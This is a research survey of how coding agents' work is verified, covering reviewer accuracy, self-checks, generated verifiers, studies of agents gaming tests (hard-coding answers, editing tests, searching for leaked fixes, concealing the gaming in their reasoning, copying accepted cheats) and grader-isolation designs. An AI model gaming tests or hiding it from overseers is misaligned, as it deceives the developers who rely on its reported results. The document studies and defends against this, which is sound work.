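| GPT-6.1 | 42% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

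Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Strictness barely improved accuracy, because the strict reviewers rejected correct and wrong implementations at nearly the same rate. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even approval from Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, is weak evidence that an implementation is correct. It accepted 92% of correct implementations and 77% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that the work is correct by only 1.2. If 9% of submissions were wrong, about 7.6% of the ones it accepted would be wrong. Its rejections are stronger evidence, because it rejected 23% of wrong implementations and 8% of correct ones. A rejection therefore nearly triples the odds that the implementation is wrong.

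Reviewers also accepted their own wrong implementations more often than other models'. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own and 37–52% of the others', while Opus 5.5 accepted 91% and 75%. They may have favoured a familiar style or misread the request in the same way again. Either would be a reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family, although in this experiment that would have improved a very weak check only slightly.

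The task was harder in one respect than ordinary code review, because most of the obvious errors were gone from each wrong implementation by the time the agent that wrote it had accepted it. Some implementations may also have been counted as wrong only because a hidden test was faulty, and a reviewer who accepted one of those would have been right.

### What undetected errors do to later work

Agents might struggle in long chains of requests because they write untidy code that is hard to extend. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had eleven models attempt the same request once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own code, after every earlier request in that code had passed its hidden tests. Success on the agent's code was one point lower on average, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so agent code that had passed the tests was nearly as good a base as the developers'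 code.

Unverified errors were more harmful. In a second experiment, the researchers let the agent continue after an error it had missed. They counted a failure only if the next request's own tests failed, to avoid counting the original error twice. Requests that follow an error tend to be harder, so the researchers also had three of the models attempt those requests on the developers' code.

| Model | Next request fails after a verified one | Fails after an undetected error | Same request fails on developers' code |
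|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 29% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 25% | 6% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both cover the same requests. By that comparison, the damage is about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the Fable 5 estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Comparing the first two columns instead would double the estimate for Fable 5 and raise the one for GPT-6 Astra by more than half.

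Errors can spread this way because later work uses earlier work. In the developers' own versions, 73% of requests after the first referred to a function, class or module that an earlier request had introduced. The agents rarely fixed these errors unprompted. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again later in the chain.

### What one outside message repaired

Cuadron and Gupta then told agents when external verification had failed and asked them for a repair, without saying what was wrong. This feedback came from the hidden tests, so it was far more reliable than any of the model reviewers.

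In one version, the agent received the message in the same conversation as the error. Five models repaired 29–45% of their errors in one round. When agents received the message after every failed request, the share of chains in which every request passed rose by 8 to 16 percentage points. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of that difference may arise because agents repair the simpler errors.

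In the other version, each repair began in a new conversation, as in the main benchmark, so the agent had to work out what the earlier code was for before fixing it. Average completion across the ten models rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, and three were too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also broke some working tests, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 points.

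More specific feedback worked better than repeating the bare message. In the continuing conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its errors after the bare message and 46% when the message also named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to match that rate and reached only 54% after eight. Results for Kimi K3 were similar.

The researchers also simulated an unreliable supervisor by rejecting correct work at random. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting one in two removed most of the benefit. A strict reviewer such as GPT-6 Astra, which rejected 58% of correct implementations, would reject correct work even more often and would also miss 40% of the errors.

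### How agents check their first solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. For each attempt, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded what its later checks found. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the official tests.

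The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. Their checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

The 52% depends on the quality of the first solutions as well as the quality of the checks. A pass multiplied the odds of correctness by about 2.3, but the published rates imply that only about 30% of first solutions were correct. With the same checks, the percentage would be much higher on easier tasks, where more first solutions are correct.

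The agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. Even so, their work after the first solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 points. Self-checking can therefore help a great deal even when passing the final check is poor evidence that the solution is correct.

Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to check their work better. Each smaller model first produced its own solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check the solution and repair it if necessary. They trained the smaller models on GLM-5.2's part of the successful attempts. This raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 17 percentage points over the untrained models, and by 4 to 9 points over models trained on complete solutions by GLM-5.2. A likely reason is that the models learned to correct the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

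### Verifiers written before any solution exists

A model can also write a verifier from the task description and use it to judge every candidate. VerifierBench tests this on 222 tasks. Of these, 47 come from SWE-bench Verified, and the others involve calling tools or changing the state of a simulated system. For each task, Yin and colleagues prepared several kinds of correct solutions, as well as solutions with ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier. They excluded 45 tasks whose official verifiers were faulty.

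The 19 models' verifiers rejected 79–96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21–70% of correct ones. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they accepted an average of 40% of correct solutions.

Verifiers that rejected every solution caused most of the false rejections, including 88–96% of those in the records for nine of the models. Separate data for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its other verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct solutions. Additional attempts cannot pass a verifier that rejects everything, but running it on one solution known to be correct would reveal the fault. In eight of the cases that Yin and colleagues traced, the agent submitted its verifier without ever having seen it accept a solution.

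The software around the model made a large difference, but the direction varied. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 from a common agent framework to Claude Code raised acceptance of correct solutions from 68% to 76% and rejection of wrong ones from 86% to 90%. Moving four GPT models to OpenAI's Codex lowered their overall scores. Reasoning settings also differed between frameworks, so the comparison does not isolate the framework's effect. When Yin and colleagues varied only the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra, its overall score barely changed.

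In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such verifiers. Three of them also worked on VerifierBench. The Veritas system gives the model that writes the verifier a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules for fields such as banking, and nine principles. One principle is to judge outcomes rather than details that the task leaves open.

The researchers measured agreement with the official verdict on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, counting a missing verdict as an error. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Veritas scored 0.72. The same agent framework scored 0.68 without the additions, and the best of the seven frameworks in the comparison scored 0.69. The advantage is small, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Adding the same material raised Codex's score on these tasks but slightly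 lowered Claude Code's.

The additions helped more on a set of customer-service tasks, where they raised the score from 0.56 to 0.79. Removing only the principles lowered the score to 0.25, because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. False rejections remained common on Terminal-Bench, where the verifiers written with Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### A critic that reports problems

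A reviewer can also describe what seems wrong and let the agent decide what to change. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with 16 other reviewing and prompting designs, counting variants, using seven coding models. In four of the 17 designs, a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was the reviewer. It started with no memory of the agent's work and could run its own checks but not edit the code. The agent then received its findings and revised the solution.

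The four critic designs raised average accuracy by 6 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench and by 4 to 7 points on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They cost 13–25% more than working without a critic on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench. Instructions at the start to verify the work had smaller and less consistent effects.

Some of the critic's benefit may come from giving the agent another chance to work. In one design without a critic, an automatic message rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to continue. This raised accuracy on SWE-bench by 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic design's 6.6. Designs of this kind cost about 50% more than the baseline, however, so the critic's clearest advantage on SWE-bench was its lower cost.

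The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench, the critic designs improved Kimi-K2.7-Code by 14 to 21 points, while several other models gained little or got worse under some designs. The results differ by multiples of about 1.15 points, which suggests that each model made around 87 attempts per design, or three attempts at each of 29 tasks. Differences of a few points for a single model could easily be due to chance.

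### Why the results differ

Some studies found that models accept too much wrong work, and others that they reject too much correct work:

| Study | What the model did | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Checked its own first complete solution | 39% | 10% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, seven lenient reviewers | Reviewed finished implementations | 77–95% | 1–8% |
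| Cuadron and Gupta, three strict reviewers | Reviewed finished implementations | 40–55% | 41–58% |
| Yin and colleagues | Wrote a verifier in advance | 4–21% | 30–79% |

In the rows for Luo and colleagues and for Yin and colleagues, a missing or unclear verdict counts as an error. The main results for Veritas and for the critic designs do not include both rates.

The wrong solutions were much harder to detect in some studies than in others. Luo and colleagues tested first solutions, which include mistakes that a simple check will reveal. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers saw only errors that had survived the author's own checks. The wrong solutions in VerifierBench included unrepaired code and partial fixes, which are easier to reject. The same model could therefore do well in one study and badly in another.

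The kind of judgement also affects strictness. A reviewer looks for faults in finished code and usually accepts the code if it finds none. A verifier written in advance has to allow for every correct solution, including ones its author never considered, so a single unnecessary requirement can exclude them all. This difference helps explain why most reviewers were lenient and most generated verifiers were strict, although the strict GPT reviewers were exceptions.

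A critic whose overall verdicts are poor can still help if it points to a specific fault, because the agent can investigate, and checking a false claim may take only a little time. Cuadron and Gupta used reviewers that returned only a verdict, but their repair experiment suggests that details matter, since naming the failing tests led to many more repairs than saying only that something had failed.

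Choosing between patches is less demanding than judging whether one patch is correct. Generated tests helped rank candidates in CodeMonkeys and R2E-Gym even though many were faulty, because a test that every candidate fails does not change the ranking. A strict verifier using the same test would reject every patch. Ranking is still vulnerable to consensus errors, in which most attempts share the same mistake.

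## Experiments on agents that game the tests

Some agents make tests pass without solving the task. Researchers call this gaming the tests, and also reward hacking, because models in training earn a reward for each pass. Honest mistakes can also pass weak tests, but an agent that games the tests is trying to pass them instead of solving the task. A clean rerun stops some kinds of gaming. Patches that game the tests in other ways have an advantage in selection, because they pass tests that honest patches sometimes fail.

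### What a clean rerun removes

An agent can write code that works only on the visible examples, like the hard-coded patch for the list function. Such a patch passes every rerun of the same tests, and only an input the agent hasn't seen will expose it.

An agent can also alter the tests or the expected answers. Restoring the official test files before the rerun undoes such edits.

Finally, an agent can reason about the grader instead of the task. It may write code that affects how the test program records a result, or search the machine for the answer. If that code is part of the patch, it can work just as well in a fresh environment, unless the verifier isolates the grader from the patched code. A copied answer also passes the rerun, although it may be a correct patch.

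In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured how often such behaviour occurs in training. An automated reviewer read records of the team's own model, Qwen-Turbo, working on tasks built from real GitHub changes, and marked behaviour that could earn a pass without proper debugging. The last column of the table is an inference from how each behaviour works, not a result of the study.

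| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests | Would restoring the tests and rerunning stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | No |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | No |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% | Not reliably |
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% | Yes, if the verifier uses its own copy |
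| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | No |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | No |
| Altering tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% | Yes |
| All attempts | | 60.0% | |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut network access where tasks didn't need it, which blocked some of the shortcuts. Gaming may still help agents pass, if they turn to it mainly when they are stuck and would have passed even less often without it.

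In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched the project's history and then the file system for the fix, a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.

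### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

A gamed pass is often hard to tell from an honest one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. For example, if the task is to recognize prime numbers, an altered test might require the function to say that 7 is not prime. The researchers let the agents read and edit the tests, but told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct patch fails the altered test, so any pass means the agent broke its instructions.

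GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. It passed 54% of the time on a version whose tests contradicted each other, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Gaming was much rarer on short programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer.

The models also gamed the tests in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the test files in more than 79% of their gamed passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing special cases for the tested inputs and returning objects that count as equal to any expected answer.

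Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only and reverted any edits before scoring, much as a clean rerun does. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but did not block gaming methods contained in the patch itself. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming. That result follows partly from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

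Instructions had a surprisingly large effect:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Gamed before | Gamed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
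| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average gaming rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on contradictory SWE-bench tasks. It also raised the average pass rate on ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones also game impossible tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used 103 records of Qwen3.5-27B working on ImpossibleBench, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. These rates don't apply directly to ordinary work, where an agent that can solve the task has less reason to cheat.

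### Gaming when an honest solution exists

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 hard programming problems, most with sound tests. The agent could read and edit a file of test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. To detect gaming, they used these held-out tests, a check for edited files, and language models as judges, then reviewed by hand anything that was flagged.

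| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test files, 145 sound problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial shortcut, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, nine faulty problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

A partial shortcut handles many inputs but not the general problem, for example by solving small cases and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as outright gaming, since it may be an agent's best effort.

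On the faulty problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast is large. A faulty test can therefore harm selection both by rejecting correct patches and by leading agents to write patches that game the tests.

The researchers also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common framework. Gaming became rarer in successive Anthropic reasoning models but showed no clear trend across all developers. Gabor and colleagues caution that better models may instead be gaming tests on harder tasks than the ones tested here.

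Zhang found that severe cases were uncommon in real coding sessions. The severe cases included agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

Agents fit their work to visible examples far more often when the task is large and the examples are few. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. For the building and extending tasks, the coding agent had a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers graded the result on six held-out cases. Eleven newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, and one of them had its two example cases hard-coded.

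In the tasks that asked for a better score on an existing benchmark, builders fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Withholding the examples wasn't a solution, because they also showed the builder what the requirement meant. On two building tasks, the held-out score rose by about 30 points when the builder got two examples instead of none.

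In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of gap on 30 large programs, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets.

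Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explains only part of the variation, since some large programs divide easily into separate parts.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, but that term is too broad for deciding whether agents cheat. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Such a failure may be unintentional, but the program would still pass a clean rerun of the visible tests, as a deliberate exploit would.

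### How selection favours gamed patches

Even rare gaming can become common among the patches that a selector submits. If g is the chance that an attempt produces a gamed patch that passes every test, and h is the chance that it produces a correct patch that does, the gamed share of passing patches is:

g / (g + h)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, each with a 5% chance of gaming the tests. All other wrong patches fail at least one test. The selector picks at random among the patches that pass every test.

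| Task | Correct patches that pass | Selector submits a correct patch | Selector submits a gamed patch | Nothing passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% of attempts | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| Hard | 10% of attempts | 54% | 27% | 20% |
| Very hard | 1% of attempts | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| Any task with a test that correct patches fail | 0% of attempts | 0% | 40% | 60% |

On the hard task, selection raises the share of gamed patches from 5% of attempts to more than 25% of submissions. In the last row, where the tasks resemble those in ImpossibleBench, the chance of submitting a gamed patch rises from 40% to 92% with fifty attempts. The gaming rate is fixed at 5% throughout the table, whereas Gui found that agents look for shortcuts mostly on the hardest problems.

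In one SpecBench experiment, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A search program called AIDE prompted Codex for successive versions and developed the ones that scored highest on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose a later version, a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones.

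This is one run, and the effect of the search method varied by agent. Codex's gap was largest when the search always kept the highest-scoring version, but the gap for another agent, OpenCode, was largest with AIDE's branching search.

A selector that reads the code can do better than one that only counts passes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model saw four candidate programs and their test results, then wrote a final version. One candidate passed by gaming the tests. When an honest candidate also passed, the final version was almost never gamed. The final version was often gamed when no honest candidate passed, most of all with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the danger is greatest on tasks that honest agents fail.

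### Does gaming spread once it is accepted?

So far, the illustration has treated attempts as independent, but agents that share code or results can also learn to game tests from one another. Hu and colleagues trained small open-weight models until they gamed a test program by making it report a pass whatever the code did. They then gave other models three, five or ten of these passing programs, from different tasks, as examples to consult.

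| Model shown ten examples | Gamed when the trick looked like ordinary test set-up | Gamed when the trick looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 was less resistant after a failure. When it saw ten examples of the disguised trick, failed at first and received the error messages, it gamed the tests in 25% of those cases.

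The researchers also removed the original source and let each model learn from the passing programs of the one before. On the full set of tasks, honest passes generally diluted the gaming. On hard tasks, it sometimes persisted or grew, and the comments justifying it in Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs became more persuasive. Hu and colleagues explain this with a growth factor:

R = kθ / u

In R = kθ/u, k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies the trick when exactly one example contains it, and u is its chance of passing when none does. While gaming is rare, an agent has about k chances to see a gamed example, and a higher rate of honest passes makes gamed examples a smaller share of those it sees. Gaming grows if R is above 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 if agents honestly pass 80% of tasks and 1.25 if they pass 40%.

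Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more directly how acceptance affects cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem contained a faulty test, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. In the main comparison, agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work.

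Part of the effect came from the acceptance rule. Single agents, who had no teammate's work to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Team agents who also had nothing to copy but were not told this cheated in 4 of 68. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass the tests, and 34% of those who saw the cheats copied them.

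In a small trial from December 2026, agents did not copy an existing hack. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran Claude Code 200 times on a small shopping library, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two tests implied a tax rate of 15% and a third contradicted them, so an agent could pass all three only by hard-coding an answer or changing the tests. In 80 of the runs, the project already contained a similar hard-coded answer, marked as approved. The agent never hard-coded the new answer, but the old one was still there at the end of all 80 runs.

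Mawer's trial doesn't refute the larger studies. Vaid found copying in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer tested Claude models of the same generation, so the two results agree where they overlap. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied readily in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the model matters more than the developer. The precedents also differed, since Vaid's agents saw working code for the test they faced, while Mawer's saw a special case for another input. Even in Mawer's one setting, finding no copying in 80 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

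A developer who generates candidate patches separately can avoid most of this risk by keeping each attempt from seeing the others' patches and results. The risk returns if later agents work on a codebase that contains an accepted hack. Mawer's agents left the old hack in place, where it would keep passing every rerun.

### Held-out tests and model judges

Held-out tests catch hard-coded answers well and partial shortcuts less well. In EvilGenie, Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests on 70 of the 145 sound problems. The held-out tests rejected six of those programs. One had hard-coded answers, three used partial shortcuts and two were legitimate attempts. The held-out tests missed three other programs that used partial shortcuts. The two legitimate attempts are false alarms for someone counting cheats, but a developer choosing a patch may still want them rejected if they mishandle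 some inputs.

EvilGenie's held-out tests were a random sample of the original ones, so they shared any gaps in the original set. SpecBench's held-out tests were more revealing because, unlike the visible ones, they checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues also showed agents some tests of this harder kind. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. More visible tests help an agent that lacked information, but they also give it more tests to fit.

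Language models that judged the code did very well in EvilGenie. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming, and two other models made no errors. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers did not review every program that the judges passed. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases, although most of these errors were debatable.

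Judges did worse on larger codebases. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a violation, they detected 86–89% of gamed passes on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. Human review of flagged cases can correct false alarms, but it can't find cases the judges missed. NIST, the US standards agency, confirmed by hand each case of successful cheating it reported in its own evaluations, but warned that its transcript-reading tool could have missed others.

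The agent's account can mislead a judge, as it misled the execution-free verifier in R2E-Gym. When Hu and colleagues' trained models gamed the tests, two Qwen models hid or disguised it in their written reasoning about 30% of the time, and Llama and Gemma models almost always did. Test results can also mislead, since most judges accepted more gamed programs when they could see that the programs had passed. It may therefore be better to show a judge the task and the patch without the reasoning or the test result. Every judge Hu and colleagues tested reduced the amount of gamed code delivered, but even the best ones rejected some genuine solutions.

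### Rewarding honest work in training

A developer can also train a model to game less. Where tests are a poor guide, the Qwen Team tried other rewards, including ones based on users' reactions to an agent's work and on an agent's inspection of a large codebase against its specification. Each of these can be gamed in a different way. For web pages, judges that only read the code or looked at fixed screenshots encouraged the model to write longer and longer code, while a judge that clicked through the running page did not.

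For ordinary programming tasks, the team kept the tests and added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalized suspicious behaviour, such as looking for the original fix. A reviewing agent regularly searched new attempts for tricks the monitor didn't know. The results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
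| Passed, nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor was used in training and in evaluating the results, so the model may have partly learned to avoid what the monitor could recognize. Still, the number of passes with nothing suspicious rose by half, which is hard to explain by concealment alone. Judged only by test results, the model trained without the monitor looks almost eight points better.

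## Engineering evidence: what a clean rerun protects

A clean rerun removes whatever the agent left on its machine, but the verifier still has to run the agent's code, and that code can affect the verdict. In one case, a patched PHP interpreter helped determine the results of its own tests. During ordinary testing, the agent's code runs alongside the program that records passes and failures, often with permission to change the same files.

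Developers usually do the rerun in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The grader is the part of the verifier that runs the tests and records the results. If the grader and the patch are in the same container, using a fresh one doesn't separate them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats even a fresh environment as untrusted once the agent's code runs there. The weakness is common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used agent benchmarks.

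### How BOBA-Bench separates the patch from the grader

Cuadron and Gupta rebuilt the grader for BOBA-Bench after an earlier version failed. They had asked a model to repair software environments in which the developers' own patches didn't pass the tests. The acceptance check ran inside the environment being repaired, and in some cases the model made the check give the expected result instead of fixing the problem. The agents under test played no part in this. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 environments they had flagged.

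The new grader uses two containers. The agent works in one, and after each request, only the project's Git data (the record of its files and changes) moves to the other, which starts from an identical copy of the original environment.

| Measure | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Separate containers for agent and grader | The grader's software, from anything the agent installed or changed |
| Only Git data crosses between them | The new environment, from leftover programs and stored results |
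| Only the administrator account can read the stored hidden tests | The secrecy of the tests |
| Patched code runs under an account without administrator rights | The grader's own files |
| Each run uses a disposable copy of the code | Later runs, from changes made during earlier ones |
| The grader collects results in memory, not from a report file | The results, from code that could rewrite such a file |
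| The grader restores the test files before every run | The content of the tests |

Separate containers alone don't protect the grader's files, because patched code could change them once it reached the second container, so that code runs with limited rights. The grader also counts only an explicit pass, so a skipped, deleted or renamed test counts as a failure. If a run alters protected test settings, every test in it fails.

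Cuadron and Gupta tested the finished grader on 20 submissions designed to defeat it, and all 20 scored zero. Five unusual but legitimate submissions all passed, including an empty one for a request that the code already satisfied, so the grader was not simply rejecting everything. A later search through 26,355 records of agents at work found no confirmed case of an agent defeating the grader, although such a search can miss cases.

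### Keeping the answers out of reach

In BOBA-Bench, the tests and the patched code still run in the same container, so their separation depends on account permissions and on the software that records the results. SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, separates them further by running the patch in one place and checking its output in another.

For the list function, an ordinary test sends 5, 2 to the function and checks that 5, 2 comes back. SplitBench would divide this into four steps:

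1. A trusted program outside the container sends in the input 5, 2 but keeps the expected answer.
2. A small program inside the container runs the patched function and returns its output.
3. SplitBench checks that the output has the right format and is not too large.
4. The trusted program compares the output with the expected answer and decides whether the patch passes.

A false report of success from inside the container has no effect, because the trusted program checks only the answers. To pass, the patched code must produce the right output for an input it first receives during grading. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets its own fresh container.

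Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert existing benchmark tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. They converted 180 of 202 tasks, and SplitBench's results matched the original graders' on 98.7% of agents' attempts. Most of the other 22 tasks involved something the design does not handle, such as a running service or a speed target.

The researchers also tested the converted tasks against 429 attempts to tamper with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of these, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's zero is partly due to the procedure, since the researchers admitted a conversion only after it rejected its attacks. The 230 acceptances are more informative, because nothing required the original graders to fail.

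SplitBench makes an exception for regression tests, where a report from inside the container can still count. This matters for selection because much of the success of R2E-Gym's hybrid selector came from regression tests. The design also relies on containers to isolate the patch, and a flaw in the container software could let the patch's code act outside them.

### Discarding the agent's working copy

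*SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure. Agents in this benchmark have to improve a project's tests, documentation and other engineering practices. When an agent finishes, the researchers save its patch, discard its container and apply the patch to an independent clean copy. As in *SWE-Master*, only the patch carries over.

This rule also catches a common honest mistake. If an agent's code depends on a file the agent created but forgot to include in the patch, the code will fail on the clean copy, as it would for anyone else who applied the patch. BOBA-Bench gets the same benefit by transferring only Git data. Its other measures address what the patch can do after the transfer, which discarding the old container does not.

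Resetting the project's files is not enough to make a used environment clean, because Git's reset commands leave installed packages, files outside the project and running programs as they were. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates containers for training coding agents and can reuse the ones it grades in. The service compares these packages, files and programs with a record made when the container was new, restores what it can, and otherwise deletes the container. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 such checks required a new container. On SWE-Gym, another set of coding tasks, 23.7% did, often because running the project had rebuilt some of its files.

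*sudo L7* (2026) describes further precautions for a benchmark in which a model grades the work. The verifier stops any programs the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file the agent could have changed. It also ignores the project's Git settings when it collects the agent's edits, because those settings could hide some of the edits.

### Testing the tests before using them

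Even a well-isolated grader can give wrong results if the environment or the tests are faulty. The basic check is to run the reference patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail.

If the reference patch fails, other correct patches may fail for the same reason. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, and 15 of them (3%) got inconsistent verdicts. For 11 of the 15, the verdict changed when the container had no access to outside networks. Blocking the network is a sensible precaution, but it can make a correct patch fail if a test needs to reach another computer.

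If an empty patch passes, the tests don't detect the problem, and an agent that did nothing would score as well as one that fixed the bug. Yan and colleagues found two such tasks and excluded them.

A developer with a new bug has no reference patch but can still run the tests on the unpatched code. The regression tests should pass there, and a test that reproduces the bug should fail. Yan and colleagues ran both checks in less than ten minutes of container time per task. However, they graded stored patches, so their check would not reveal a fault in the step that extracts a patch from an agent's workspace.

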